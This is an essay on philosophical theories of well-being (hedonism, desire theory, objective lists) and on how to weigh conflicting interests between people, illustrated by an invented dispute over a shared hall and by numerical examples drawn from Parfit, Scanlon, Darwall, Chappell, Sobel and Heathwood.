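# Weighing the well-being of several people affected by one system

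## What well-being is and what weighing it between people requires

Well-being, also called welfare or prudential value, is what is good in itself for a person, as distinct from what merely helps to bring it about. It has long been a central topic of ethics, and it becomes a practical problem whenever one decision affects several people whose interests conflict. A government that sets a tax, for example, has to judge how much each person stands to gain or lose, and then decide what to do when no option is best for everyone. Moral philosophers and welfare economists have both worked on this problem, mostly with different tools.

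In an invented case, an apartment building's management system must set a single evening rule for the shared hall, either keeping it quiet or allowing choir rehearsals. Ana is ill and sleeps in the flat above the hall. Ben has devoted his life to the choir, and Chloe likes to listen. Either rule will be bad for at least one of them.

The system has to determine how each rule would be *good for* Ana, Ben and Chloe, which is a separate matter from moral worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a gift to a development charity. The gift may be morally good, and its effects may be good for the people it reaches, while it remains an open question whether giving was good for the donor. Similarly, if Ana were a spiteful neighbour, sleep would be just as good for her. Someone might think she deserved it less, but they could only make that further judgement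 after working out what would benefit her.

Material conditions are also separate from well-being, because they are causes of it. Heathwood (2010), in *Welfare*, contrasts the philosopher's question with the advice of psychologists and economists, who might recommend marriage or regular exercise. Such things are good for people because of their effects, and a full account of why they are good has to end in something that is good apart from its effects. Equal floor space or equal hours in the hall would therefore not guarantee equal well-being.

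Well-being is hardest to distinguish from the life a person has most reason to choose. Heathwood points out that someone could believe that well-being is only pleasure and still think that people should aim at excellence, in chess or rock climbing for example, even apart from any duties to others. The choir may leave Ben poor and anxious, and he may still have most reason to stay in it. A survey that asked him how much the choir matters would then measure something other than how much it benefits him. Heathwood suspects that some of the long dispute over well-being arises because one side is describing the life most worth choosing and the other is describing the life in which a person is best off.

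### Three families of theories

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, sorted the accounts of well-being into three families, and the grouping has become standard.

**Hedonism** is the theory that a person's well-being consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain. In its simplest form, which goes back to Jeremy Bentham, the value of an experience depends on its intensity and duration, and the value of a life is the balance of pleasure over pain in it. The theory is attractive because it is hard to see how something could benefit a person who never enjoyed it.

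The standard objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give its users any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel, with no way to tell them from the real thing. Most people say they would not plug in for life, though the machine offers more pleasure than the life they have. Hedonists reply that people who value reading or friendship for its own sake tend to get more pleasure than people who chase pleasure directly, so a hedonist should expect, and even welcome, our reluctance to plug in. This reply weakens the reluctance as evidence against hedonism but gives hedonism no independent support, and the dispute remains open.

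**Desire theory** ties well-being to the satisfaction of a person's desires or preferences. A desire is satisfied when the desired thing happens, whether or not the person feels pleased. Heathwood imagines a woman who has little interest in pleasure and wants to climb the world's tallest peaks. Her life plausibly goes well to the extent that she climbs them. The theory's main attraction is that it respects what the person herself cares about. Economists had a further reason for adopting it, since pleasure is hard to observe, whereas choices seem to reveal preferences.

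Desire theorists usually restrict which desires count, for instance to informed desires about one's own life, but strange desires can meet both conditions. John Rawls imagined a gifted mathematician whose overriding wish is to count blades of grass. She knows her options, and the wish is about how to spend her own days. Some desire theorists accept that, if she really is informed and free of neurosis, counting grass is best for her. Others think the case refutes desire theory. Further argument seems unlikely to move either side.

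**Objective-list theory** is the view that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's sample list of good things includes moral goodness, knowledge, the development of one's abilities, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty. His bad things include deception and the loss of liberty. The theory attracts people because it explains my desire not to be deceived by the fact that deception is bad for me, whereas a desire theory holds that deception is bad for me because I want not to be deceived.

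Heathwood's counterexample is a carpenter who finds the highest forms of intellectual activity hollow and is much happier working at his trade and playing softball after work. It is hard to believe that his life would go better for him if he went through the motions of studying organic chemistry for its own sake. Heathwood also argues that to reward someone is to benefit them, and nobody rewards a friend with a good that the friend doesn't care about at all. Some philosophers respond with a hybrid theory, on which a person benefits by *enjoying* things that are worth enjoying. This helps with the carpenter example, though perhaps not completely. Suppose that a friend would be ecstatic at a Madonna concert and would mildly enjoy a Miles Davis concert. A hybrid theorist who rates Davis's music highly enough must say that the Davis concert would benefit the friend more, which seems wrong.

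### The hall in numbers

We assume for now that the same scale applies to all three residents, so that a point for Ana is worth as much as a point for Ben. This is a large assumption. The table gives each person's gain from quiet nights, and a negative number means the person would do better with rehearsals.

| Measure | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Result of adding up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | +6 | −3 | −1 | Quiet wins by 2 |
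| Strength of desire | +4 | −7 | −1 | Rehearsals win by 4 |
| Objective list | +3 health | −4 achievement | 0 | Depends on the exchange rate |

The figures are made up but plausible. Noise at night hurts Ana badly, but illness has taught her to ask for little, so her desire for quiet is weaker than her discomfort. Rehearsals are hard work for Ben and give him only moderate enjoyment, but he wants them more than anything else in his life.

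The objective list in the bottom row contains only health and achievement, so Chloe's pleasure in listening does not count. Quiet provides 3 units of health and rehearsals provide 4 units of achievement, so quiet wins if a unit of health is worth more than 4/3 of a unit of achievement. If the two units are worth the same, rehearsals win, 4 to 3. If a unit of health is worth one and a half times as much, quiet wins, 4.5 to 4. The list does not specify how much health is worth relative to achievement. Heathwood makes the same point with the knowledge a person gets from a newspaper article and the freedom that drivers gain from a higher speed limit, and notes that some philosophers doubt whether there is any fact about how the two compare.

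So the choice of theory determines the decision about the hall. But some utilitarians hold that it seldom matters in practice, because people mostly want things that are worth having and mostly enjoy getting what they want. This argument has considerable merit. *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020), from the Happier Lives Institute, which researches how to raise well-being around the world, observes that someone who is happy, successful, wise and loved does well on every plausible theory. Heathwood likewise thinks we can know that malnutrition and disease are bad for people without knowing which theory is true.

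On every row of the table, Ana gains from quiet, Ben loses, and Chloe does not gain. The theories agree about what is good or bad for each person, but they differ over how much. Agreement about direction is enough to decide a case when everyone's interests point the same way, as they would over repairing the building's boiler. It is also enough when one stake is so large that no reasonable set of magnitudes could reverse the result, which is probably why disease is such a convincing example. In the case of the hall, the interests conflict and no stake is that large, so the decision depends on how much each person gains or loses.

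But invented numbers can show only that the theories may give different answers, not how often they do. The Happier Lives Institute treats that empirical question as largely open. Its main example of a difference is income. A high income raises people's satisfaction with their lives more than it raises their happiness from moment to moment, and the institute links life satisfaction to desires about one's life as a whole.

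*Does the choice of well-being measure matter empirically?* (Decancq and Neumann, 2016) offers a broader test. It applies five measures of well-being to a German household survey from 2010: income, an index of objective goods, a measure of subjective well-being, and two measures that economists build from people's preferences. Less than 1% of the people surveyed fell into the bottom tenth on all five, compared with the 10% that perfect agreement would have produced. This suggests that the theories of well-being do not readily agree in practice, but the evidence is limited. The measures match the three theories only loosely, and income matches none of them. Errors in survey answers would reduce the overlap even if the theories agreed. The figure also concerns who is worst off, not which policy is best. Still, a rule that favours the worst off requires knowing who they are, and in this survey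 that depended heavily on the measure used.

### From one person's good to a decision between people

Once the building's managers settle on a theory, they still need to know whether Ben's well-being gives *them* any reason to act. Philosophers divide reasons into agent-neutral and agent-relative ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains Thomas Nagel's version of this division with a telephone call. I have a reason to phone a friend because it would make her happy. If the principle behind that reason is that a person has reason to promote any act that will make someone happy, the reason is agent-neutral, because the condition doesn't mention the person who has the reason. I would have as much reason to phone a stranger who would enjoy the call equally. If the principle is instead that a person has reason to promote an act that will make *that person's own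 friend* happy, the reason is agent-relative, because the condition refers to the person who has it. Egoists, who think that each of us should pursue our own welfare, recognise only agent-relative reasons. Utilitarians, who count welfare no matter whose it is, work with agent-neutral ones.

In the hall, the managers might reason that quiet would relieve someone's pain. That reason seems agent-neutral, meaning it applies to them as much as to Ana. Ben's reason is that rehearsing would advance his own project. If that is a reason only for Ben, the managers have no reason to let him rehearse, however strong his own reason is. The definition of well-being doesn't settle whether they have one, since something can be very good for Ben without yet being a reason for anyone else.

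If the managers do have reason to care about all three residents, they have to compare them, and they can do so in two ways. A level comparison is a judgement that one person is better or worse off than another. A unit comparison is a judgement that one person would gain or lose more than another. Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, give exact definitions. Let *w*ᵢ(*x*) be the well-being of person *i* in outcome *x*. Then *w*ᵢ(*x*) ≥ *w*ⱼ(*y*) means that *i* in *x* is at least as well off as *j* in *y*, which is a level comparison. Unit comparisons set one difference against another. On the pleasure figures,

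*w*_Ana(quiet) − *w*_Ana(rehearsals) = 6, and *w*_Ben(rehearsals) − *w*_Ben(quiet) = 3,

so Ana has twice as much at stake as Ben.

Levels of well-being can't be worked out from these differences. Ana might be at 10 with rehearsals and 16 with quiet, while Ben is at 53 with rehearsals and 50 with quiet, which makes her far worse off than him under either rule. If we add 60 to both of Ana's figures, she is better off than Ben under either rule, but her gain from quiet is still 6 and the sum still favours quiet by 2. Someone who only adds up gains can ignore this change, but someone who gives priority to the worse off has to take it into account. The period also matters, because Ana may be worse off than Ben this year and better off over her whole life. Adler and Decancq take lifetime well-being as the proper measure in principle.

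Any way of weighing these people's interests, whether or not anyone spells it out, contains an answer to four questions:

1. Which interests count?
2. On what scale?
3. With what weight?
4. By what aggregation rule, that is, by what rule for turning many gains and losses into one ranking of the options?

Keeping them apart is useful because people who agree on one can disagree on another. Adler's *Well-Being and Equity* treats the choice between pleasure, preference and objective goods as one issue, and the comparison of different people's well-being as another that arises for all three. The framework in Adler and Decancq is divided in a similar way. A well-being measure turns each outcome into a list of numbers, one per person, based on the chosen interests and scale. A separate rule, the social welfare function, then ranks the lists and includes the weights and the method of aggregation.

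The theories of well-being bear mainly on which interests count, and the table shows that this can change the result. The scale matters just as much. If each point of Ben's pleasure were worth two of Ana's, his loss would be 6 instead of 3, and rehearsals would win by 1. Weight can also change the result. Rehearsals win by 4 on the desire figures, but if Ana's interest counts double because she is ill, her 4 becomes 8 and the two sides tie. At any higher weight, quiet wins. The aggregation rule can reverse the result even when the numbers and weights stay the same. Adding up the pleasure figures favours quiet, while a majority vote favours rehearsals by two to one, since a vote counts Chloe's loss of 1 as heavily as Ana's gain of 6.

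## Why one person's well-being gives other people reasons

Whether six points of pleasure for Ana should count as much as six for Ben depends on why the managers should care about either of them. Philosophers have given at least four answers. Well-being may be good no matter who has it, or Ana and Ben may themselves be worth caring about. The managers may take on reasons Ana and Ben already have, or they may owe the residents a rule that nobody could reasonably reject. On all four answers, the managers have some reason not to ignore Ben, but the answers differ on how much his loss should count and, to some extent, on what his loss is.

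### Impartial benevolence

Henry Sidgwick gave the classic argument that well-being is good no matter who has it, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). It has two premises:

1. From "the point of view of the Universe", as he put it, one individual's good is no more important than any other's.
2. A rational being ought to aim at good generally, and not only at some part of it.

He concluded that each of us ought to regard another person's good as much as our own, except where it is smaller, or where we are less sure what it is or whether we can bring it about. So the managers could give Ben's enjoyment less weight because they were only guessing at it, but not because it was Ben's. In *The Status of Well-Being*, Scanlon (1996) similarly describes the utilitarian moral outlook as that of a benefactor impartially concerned with everyone.

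On this account equal amounts of well-being count equally, and the managers should simply add up everyone's well-being. But the first premise doesn't establish that they should add. A rule is impartial if swapping two people's places makes no difference to the result, and a rule that always favours the worst-off resident also meets this condition. The argument for adding depends on the idea of "good generally", which Sidgwick treats as a whole with each individual's good as a part, so that a larger gain to Ana makes up for a smaller loss to Ben. Someone who doubts that there is such a whole, or that its size is the simple sum of its parts, can accept the first premise and still reject the conclusion.

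Sidgwick also conceded that the argument cannot persuade a careful egoist. If Ben claims that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, the managers can ask him why other people's happiness isn't good as well. He can avoid this question by claiming only that he ought to pursue his own happiness, because the argument depends on his making a claim about what is good from the universe's point of view.

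### Are people only containers for well-being?

Many critics think that a benefactor of Sidgwick's kind cares about the wrong thing. John Rawls complained that utilitarianism does not take the distinction between persons seriously. Peter Singer offered the image of sentient beings as receptacles of something valuable, where it doesn't matter if one breaks as long as its contents can be moved to another without spilling. In *Value Receptacles*, Chappell (2015) separates several complaints that this image combines and argues that none of them counts against the best form of utilitarianism.

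One objection to counting only total well-being is that it seems to make it an improvement when someone dies in the prime of life and a marginally happier person takes her place. Chappell answers that death can also be bad because it cuts short a person's plans and projects, and that a utilitarian can add this to the total as a loss in its own right.

Another complaint is that utilitarians care about pleasure and not about people. Suppose Bob is in agony and two utilitarians want to relieve him. One wants there to be less pain in the universe, and Bob happens to be where the pain is. The other wants to help Bob, and thinks pain is bad because it is bad for the person who has it. If they became convinced that some pain was good for Bob in itself, only the first would still want to get rid of it. Chappell agrees that the first utilitarian's outlook is perverse, but utilitarians can take the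 second's.

The hardest complaint is about interchangeability. Chappell imagines Connie the Consequentialist, who has two poisoned patients and enough anti-venom for one. Total welfare will be the same whichever she saves, so she feels indifferent, as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell thinks this is a deep moral mistake. Money is interchangeable because nobody wants particular bills for their own sake, and Connie is treating each patient as a means to a single end, the total. Indifference is fine when I choose which foot to have massaged, but on the view he recommends, each person's welfare is a *separate* final value. A better Connie would have two equally strong desires, one for each patient, and would feel torn between them.

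The philosopher Seth Lazar has argued that this doesn't change any weights. Chappell (2018), in *Acts, Attitudes, and the Separateness of Persons*, quotes his objection that the improved utilitarian can reach exactly the same verdicts as the crude one, though the separateness of persons was supposed to bear on what we ought to *do*, not on our attitudes while we do it. Lazar is right about the verdicts. Quiet still wins by 2 on the pleasure figures, whether the managers think of the residents as Connie does or as Chappell recommends. Chappell, in *Separate people have independent value*, more or less accepts this. He thinks that a trade-off between two people involves more reasons on both sides than a trade-off within one life, and that these balance out, so the choice is no harder to justify but causes more angst. So the reply bears on what the managers should regret. Ana's sleep doesn't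 replace Ben's lost evenings, and they should feel his loss as a loss while giving it the same weight as before.

Lazar's other objection seems weaker. According to *Constitutive Instrumentality* (Chappell 2018), Lazar argues that Connie's original attitude is a straw man, because aggregate well-being is just everyone's well-being taken together, so nobody could value the whole for its own sake and the parts only as means. But people often have this attitude to money. My savings are just my dollars taken together, and I don't care about any particular dollar.

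Chappell has a good answer if the critics meant that utilitarians fail to value individuals. If they meant that one person's gain can't cancel another's loss, he rejects their view rather than accommodating it. He regards this second objection as an ordinary disagreement about cases, which gives utilitarians no independent reason to worry. Critics usually support it by pointing out that Ben gets nothing back when Ana sleeps, whereas someone who gives up comfort now gets better health later. Scanlon, who is not a utilitarian, doubts part of this contrast. Giving up present comfort for one's own future health also feels like a sacrifice, and he denies that a fully rational person would stop feeling this way. The contrast is therefore less sharp than it looks, though Ben and Ana are still different people.

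### Care for each person

Darwall (2002), in *Welfare and Rational Care*, begins with the person instead of the total. He holds that what is good for someone just *is* what one ought to want for her, for her sake, insofar as one cares about her. The words "for her sake" matter, because I could want a person to do well out of habit or whim, much as a miser comes to want money for itself. If I care about *her*, I will be sad when she suffers, and not merely frustrated that one of my wishes has failed. The account gives other people reasons in four steps:

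1. What is good for Ana is what people ought to want for her insofar as they care about her.
2. To care about Ana is to accept that she is worth caring about.
3. Ana is in fact worth caring about.
4. So Ana's good gives people reasons, whether or not they happen to care about her.

Darwall supports this with the case of a depressed man who stays in bed. The man admits that going out with friends would be better for him, but asks why that matters. His mistake is to think that he isn't worth caring for. He isn't contradicting himself, though he would be if "good for me" simply meant "what I have reason to pursue". Rodogno (2007), in *On the Importance of Well-being*, takes Darwall to mean that my well-being gives me reasons only if I care about myself. Darwall explicitly rejects this because such reasons would lapse whenever the caring stopped, and he bases them on the person's worth instead.

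A natural objection is that Darwall has the order backwards, since caring about someone seems to be a response to what is good for her. He replies with the example of a novelist who happily believes that his book has sold 10,000 copies when it has sold 12. Two of the novelist's friends could agree about all the facts and still disagree about whether this belief is good for him, and Darwall can't see what they would be disagreeing about except whether to want it for his sake. The example makes it plausible that the friends disagree about values rather than facts. It doesn't show that their disagreement has to involve care, because they might just disagree about what makes a life go well.

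Another difficulty is that love seems to extend beyond welfare. A loving parent may want her son to be honest even if honesty makes him worse off. Darwall could say that she doesn't want this for *his sake* in the relevant sense, but then "for his sake" comes close to meaning "for his good", and the definition may be circular. He responds by treating care as a psychological state that, like fear, we can identify without defining it. Whether the state psychologists identify concerns only a person's welfare is partly an empirical question.

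Wolf (2006), in *Deconstructing welfare*, distinguishes Darwall's account of what welfare is from his account of what benefits people. The two are logically independent, so the managers could adopt the whole theory of care and still not know whether a night's sleep benefits Ana more than a rehearsal benefits Ben.

Suppose they do know. They ought to want quiet insofar as they care about Ana, and rehearsals insofar as they care about Ben. Darwall's definition covers one person at a time, so it doesn't imply anything about what they ought to want on the whole. To get a rule, they must also assume that the residents are equally worth caring about, that concern grows in proportion to the benefit at stake, and that separate concerns add up.

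Chappell defends the last of these additions. If I want fudge and chocolate only because I want something sweet, getting one may leave me with no interest in the other. But if I want two separate things, such as a dessert today and a walk tomorrow, I would rather have both than just one. Similarly, someone who cares separately about five people will want all five saved more than she wants one of them saved. Chappell contrasts Amy, who wants each person to flourish, with Jim, whose only moral desire is that the worst-off position be as good as possible, so he stops caring about anyone's suffering as soon as he finds somebody worse off.

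It is hard to prefer Jim. But there are people in between, and Chappell's argument doesn't count against them. Suppose that the managers' concern for each resident depends only on that resident's own level of well-being, so that they rank the two rules by

*f*(*w*_Ana) + *f*(*w*_Ben) + *f*(*w*_Chloe).

Everyone counts separately, whatever *f* is. If *f*(*w*) = *w*, the managers add up well-being as Amy does. If *f* flattens out as *w* rises, the same gain matters more the worse off its recipient is. For example, rehearsals won by 4 on the figures for strength of desire. Suppose that, with the same differences, Ana would be at 10 with rehearsals and 14 with quiet, Ben at 57 and 50, and Chloe at 51 and 50. If *f* is the square root, quiet now wins narrowly, because it is worth about 0.58 to Ana, while rehearsals are worth about 0.48 to Ben and 0.07 to Chloe.

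Caring about each person separately supports adding up their well-being in some way, but it doesn't settle how much a point of well-being is worth at different levels. Ordinary care may even favour counting a point for more when the person is worse off. A mother with one sick child and one healthy child may well put a small gain for the sick child ahead of a larger gain for the healthy one, and we wouldn't usually conclude that she loved the healthy one less.

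### Taking on another person's reasons

A third thought is that Ben's well-being matters to others because it matters to Ben. Scanlon finds this thought behind a common assumption, which his lecture sets out to undermine, that a single notion of well-being plays three roles. It guides a rational person's decisions when only she is concerned, it is what a friend or parent has reason to promote for her, and it is how her interests enter moral argument. People usually take her own decisions to be the primary case, and suppose that friends and moralists care about her well-being because of its importance to her. As an argument this might run:

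1. Ben has reason to promote his own well-being.
2. When a person has reason to promote something, others have reason to help him do so.
3. So others have reason to promote Ben's well-being.

Under this argument, weight depends on the strength of the person's own reasons, which creates a problem. A child's grandparents have very strong reasons to want her to recover from an illness. If bystanders took on all these reasons at full strength, they would have more reason to save a child with four grandparents than to save an orphan with the same illness, even leaving aside the grandparents' grief. Some reasons may not pass to other people at all, as Nagel argued with the example of a man who wants to climb a mountain.

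Scanlon rejects the first premise because, he argues, people make little use of the idea of their own well-being. If someone asks why I listen to music, I can answer that I enjoy it. It would be true but strange to add that a life with enjoyment in it is a better life. He concludes that well-being is an "inclusive good", made up of things that are good in their own right and not because they contribute to it. When I think about my own well-being, I think about the music, the friends and the work that make it up.

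Rodogno replies to the version of this argument in Scanlon's 1998 book. He thinks that well-being guides people implicitly, as a background constraint. A man who is going to the cinema because he will enjoy it does not need to add that enjoyment is good for him. But when a well-informed friend mentions that the cinema has received several credible bomb threats, he stays at home because going might not be good for him. Similarly, a person may value a friendship for its own sake and still ask, after months of exhausting demands, whether it is doing her any good.

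Rodogno also argues that Scanlon must either give up the idea that well-being has parts, such as enjoyment, achievement and friendship, or allow that people have reason to pursue those parts for the sake of well-being. These goods can conflict, so something must regulate the choice among them. If it isn't well-being, then nothing guarantees that a person's choices contribute to her well-being, and there is little reason to call these goods parts of it. This doesn't seem to follow, because friendship could be part of what makes my life good for me even if I never consult the idea of a good life when choosing between my friends and my work.

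The cinema case is more persuasive, but Rodogno wants it to support the stronger conclusion that nobody ever has most reason to do what is worse for him, moral considerations aside. He imagines Michelangelo choosing between a life of great art with little ease or pleasure and a life of ease and pleasure with no great art. If the easy life is better for Michelangelo and nothing moral is at stake, Rodogno finds it counterintuitive that he should choose the art. I doubt that most people share this intuition. Ben's choir may be a modest example of the same kind of choice. Even if the cinema case gives well-being a place in Ben's thinking, well-being serves only as a warning that he is giving up too much for the choir, and the managers can't use it to tell how much the choir is worth.

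The second premise has problems of its own. Scanlon sorts the things that I have reason to promote into three classes, and asks what reason a benefactor would have to promote them for me:

| What I have reason to promote | My reason | My benefactor's reason |
|---|---|---|
| My pleasure, health and comfort | It will benefit me | The same: it will benefit me |
| My family's safety, my city's glory | They are mine, but I do it for their sake | It will benefit me, or I want it |
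| Saving Venice or the rain forest | It is worth saving | To save it *for me* would be odd; to help my campaign succeed would make more sense |

The reason transfers unchanged to another person only in the top row. If a benefactor rescues my daughter as a favour to me, he acts for my sake, whereas I would hope to act for hers. The Venice case is stranger, because the reasons to save the city have nothing to do with me. A wealthy man who recognised them would already have as much reason to save it as I do.

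Ben's choir probably belongs partly in each row. He enjoys singing a little, he is loyal to *his* choir, and he thinks the music is worth performing. If the managers share the last reason, they have it because of the music, and it would be just as strong if Ben didn't care. If they want to help Ben because it would be good for him, their reason is different from his and may not be equally strong. In both cases, the weight Ben gives the choir in his own deliberation doesn't determine the weight it should have in theirs.

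Friends sometimes have reason to help with a person's aims even when this reduces her well-being. Scanlon imagines that he has good reason to become an artist or a labour organiser, though it will make his life worse for him, and that he needs help from his friends or family to do it. He thinks they may well have reason to help, but it depends on whether they are friends, lovers or parents. Darwall sees a tension in such cases between concern for a person and respect for her as someone who makes her own choices. Building managers are not close to Ben in any of these ways, and it is unclear whether they owe him concern or respect.

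Taking on someone's reasons seems simplest if well-being is satisfied desire. Ben wants to rehearse, his desire gives him a reason to, and the managers take on that reason. Scanlon objects that Ben's reason comes from whatever he sees in singing, and hardly ever from the mere fact that he wants to sing. He thinks this also counts against desire theories of well-being, since it would be odd if what made a life better gave nobody a reason to pursue it.

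Heathwood argues in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare* that a desire theorist can agree with Scanlon that a desire on its own isn't a source of reasons, and still keep the whole theory. On a desire theory, what benefits a person is the combination of wanting something and its coming about, and that combination can be a source of reasons. Heathwood compares this to knowledge. If knowledge is good for me, I have reason to read an informative newspaper article. Part of knowing something is its being true, but it doesn't follow that I have any reason to make things true.

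He has a separate argument based on timing. In an example from Richard Brandt, a six-year-old wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. If he no longer has that wish 44 years later, whoever plans the party can ignore it. Satisfying a desire benefits a person only if he still has the desire when it is satisfied. Since acts affect only the future, the desires that matter to a present choice are the ones he will have later, and he may not care now about what he will want then. A smoker may be unable to care now about the desires that lung cancer will frustrate, but he still has a reason to stop. The usual arguments for basing reasons on desires rely on the premise that a reason must be able to motivate the person now, so they can't be extended to desires he doesn't yet have.

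One could object that the argument from timing depends on a choice of words, because reasons that depend on future desires still depend on desires. David Sobel has made this objection to a similar argument by Parfit. The argument from combinations avoids it and seems to me sufficient by itself. Together, the two arguments give the managers a more exact idea of what to count. They should ask whether Ben will still want to rehearse when the evenings come, and how urgently he asks for them today is only evidence about that.

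### Well-being as a ground for objecting

Scanlon himself thinks we should test a moral principle by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject it. A person's interests can give her grounds for objecting. If the managers propose rehearsals until midnight, Ana can object that she would lose sleep, and they need a rule they can justify *to her*. They don't need to want her life to go as well as possible, as her parents might. Scanlon thinks we owe people in general something more limited and specific, such as relieving their pain when we can do so without great sacrifice.

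Some objections aren't about well-being, so we can't always measure the strength of an objection by the well-being that the objector stands to lose. For example, Ben could object to a rule that allowed everyone except him to book the hall, even if he never wanted to book it.

Scanlon adds that well-being is largely indeterminate until a person has chosen his aims. He thinks a large part of well-being is success in one's main aims, provided they are worth pursuing. Before Ben took up singing, evenings in the hall might have done very little for him. Someone drafting a rule for all future tenants doesn't know which of them will sing, and can use only the placeholder "success in one's main rational aims, whatever these may be".

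The drafter could write a rule that requires the managers to promote each tenant's well-being once they know what it consists of. Or she could base the rule on more definite things that everyone has reason to want, such as undisturbed sleep and a fair chance to use the hall. Choosing between these approaches is already a moral decision. If Ben takes up an aim that requires the hall every evening, his neighbours have to make room for it under the first approach, while under the second he gets his fair chance and must fit his singing into that. So Scanlon denies that well-being could give moral argument a starting point free of moral assumptions.

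The indeterminacy has limits. Pain and illness are bad for nearly everyone, whatever their aims, and Scanlon includes health and freedom from pain among the things that matter when a person chooses how to live. Ana's side of the dispute is therefore fairly determinate from the start. Ben's is too by now, because he chose his aim long ago. The argument is much stronger against a drafter who wants to maximise the well-being of unknown tenants than against managers who know all three residents.

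On this account, the managers should weigh objections by their strength, which can differ from how much well-being is at stake or how much someone cares. Scanlon had already argued in 1975 that wanting something badly doesn't by itself create a strong claim to help. His example was a man who would go without decent food to build a monument to his god. Ana's objection is probably stronger even on the desire figures, where Ben has more to lose, because nearly anyone would have reason to want sleep when ill.

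But the method can't support more than "probably" here. Scanlon allows moral ideas to help determine how strong an objection is, as long as the argument doesn't presuppose the principle it is meant to justify. That condition prevents circularity, but two managers could follow the method conscientiously and still rank Ana's and Ben's objections differently. They would also have to decide whether Chloe's small objection to quiet can be added to Ben's, and contractualists like Scanlon limit that kind of adding.

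## Which desires count when others must weigh them

If well-being is satisfied desire, anyone who weighs people's interests has to decide which of their desires to count. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) begins with the simplest answer, that every desire counts and satisfying a stronger one is a larger benefit. The standard counterexample is Parfit's stranger. Suppose I meet a woman with a disease that doctors believe is fatal, and out of sympathy I strongly want her to recover. She does, but we never meet again and I never hear of it. On the simplest theory, her recovery made *my* life go better, which Parfit found implausible.

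Crediting someone with a benefit they didn't get looks like a small error when we consider a single life, but it does more damage when someone has to choose between people. Suppose a clinic has one course of a treatment that both Ana and Ben want. Ana's desire for it has strength 5 and Ben's has strength 6, on a scale that we again assume applies to both. Three passengers who once met Ana on a train each want her to recover, with strength 1, and will never learn whether she does. If the clinic counts only the patients' desires, Ben gets the treatment by 6 to 5. If it counts every desire, Ana's total is 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8, and Ben goes without treatment because more people have taken a liking to Ana.

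If the simplest theory is true, four people benefit when Ana gets the treatment, and the clinic counts each of them once. Ana's recovery enters the total once through her own desire and three times through other people's, but no one's benefit is counted twice. Someone who objects to the result might say that the passengers don't really benefit, which is a claim about well-being, or that they do benefit but Ben shouldn't lose the treatment because of it, which is a claim about fairness.

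### A dilemma about preferences

Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, argues that the problem is general. He addresses consequentialists who want to promote well-being and take it to be the satisfaction of preferences. Either everything that matters to a person contributes to her well-being, or only some of it does, and he thinks both options create problems for their view.

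If every desire counts, altruists lose out. The philosopher Allan Gibbard gives an example in which Iago and Desdemona have to share a cake. Iago wants all of it. Desdemona would happily eat all of it if the rest would otherwise go to waste, but she wants half because she thinks an even split is fair. A divider who splits the difference between their first choices gives Iago three quarters and Desdemona one quarter, so she gets less only because she was fair-minded.

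If Desdemona also accepts the divider's moral theory, things get worse. She concludes that a quarter is what she ought to have, and since she wants to do what is right, a quarter becomes her new first choice. The divider now has to split the difference again. If *d*ₙ is the share she wants at one stage, the share she gets at the next is

*d*ₙ₊₁ = (*d*ₙ + 0)/2 = *d*ₙ/2,

because Iago's first choice leaves her with nothing. Her share runs through 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 towards zero. The process ends only when she most wants Iago to have the whole cake. Sobel takes it to be obvious that there are other ways of being moral.

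The clinic could do the same thing to Ben without any passengers. Suppose his sympathy for Ana lowers his preference for getting the treatment himself from 6 to 4. He now loses to her by 5 to 4. This is double counting in a stricter sense, because Ana's interest counts once as her own desire and again as a reduction in Ben's. The economist Kenneth Arrow admitted that this kind of case had always bothered him. Sobel quotes him as writing that "penalizing altruists hardly seems reasonable", though Arrow found it hard to state a coherent position.

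Counting every desire also makes it hard to see why anyone would accept the clinic's decision. If all of Ben's concerns, including his moral ones, already count in the total as part of his own good, he has no other concern that could lead him to accept a result that is worse for him. Arrow's theory relied on an imagined official whose only aim was to carry out other citizens' values, but it is odd if only that official can care about a fair result.

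Perhaps only some preferences should count. Sobel asks whether you would rather save 10,000 acres of rain forest or get an important boost to your career. Someone could choose the forest without thinking it would benefit her more than the career boost. But if we then promote only her well-being, we give no weight to what she cares about most. Sobel compares this to a waiter who takes an order for salad, asks what the customer would want if health didn't matter, and brings ice cream. The waiter has acted on one of the customer's preferences, but not the one the customer wanted him to act on.

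A consequentialist could reply that moral preferences can safely be excluded from each person's well-being, because concern for other people is taken into account when the clinic adds everyone's well-being together. Sobel agrees that this would work if all our motives were either self-interested or impartial, but many fall in between. People care about their country, family or department beyond what they gain from its success, and they don't care about everyone equally. Sobel imagines developing a wish to maximise the welfare of people named David, which would be neither a moral concern nor a concern for his own good. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill one person to save several has a different complaint. Her conviction is a moral one, but adding up everyone's well-being doesn't take it into account, because she objects to the adding up itself.

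### Can an unrestricted theory allow for self-sacrifice?

The usual argument for excluding some desires is that self-sacrifice would otherwise be impossible. It comes from the philosopher Mark Overvold, who imagined a father with four sons, little money and a large life insurance policy. The father wants more than anything to send his sons to an expensive college. He kills himself, making it look like an accident, and the insurance pays for their education. He has plainly sacrificed himself, but an unrestricted desire theory seems unable to allow this:

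1. An act is a self-sacrifice only if it is voluntary, informed, and worse for the person than some alternative.
2. If an act is voluntary and informed, it is what the person most wants to do.
3. What an informed person most wants to do is best for him.
4. So no act is a self-sacrifice.

Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, rejects step 3 without excluding any desires. Step 3 follows if a desire theorist ranks the lives open to the father by which one he now prefers. But the theorist can instead score each life by the desires the father would satisfy over its whole course, minus those he would frustrate. Suppose the short life contains 20 points of satisfaction from now on, mostly because the sons go to college. The long life contains 100 points of satisfaction and 30 of frustration, including years of regret about the college. The long life is then better for him, by 70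 to 20, even though he prefers the short one, and he gives up 50 points for his sons by choosing the short life.

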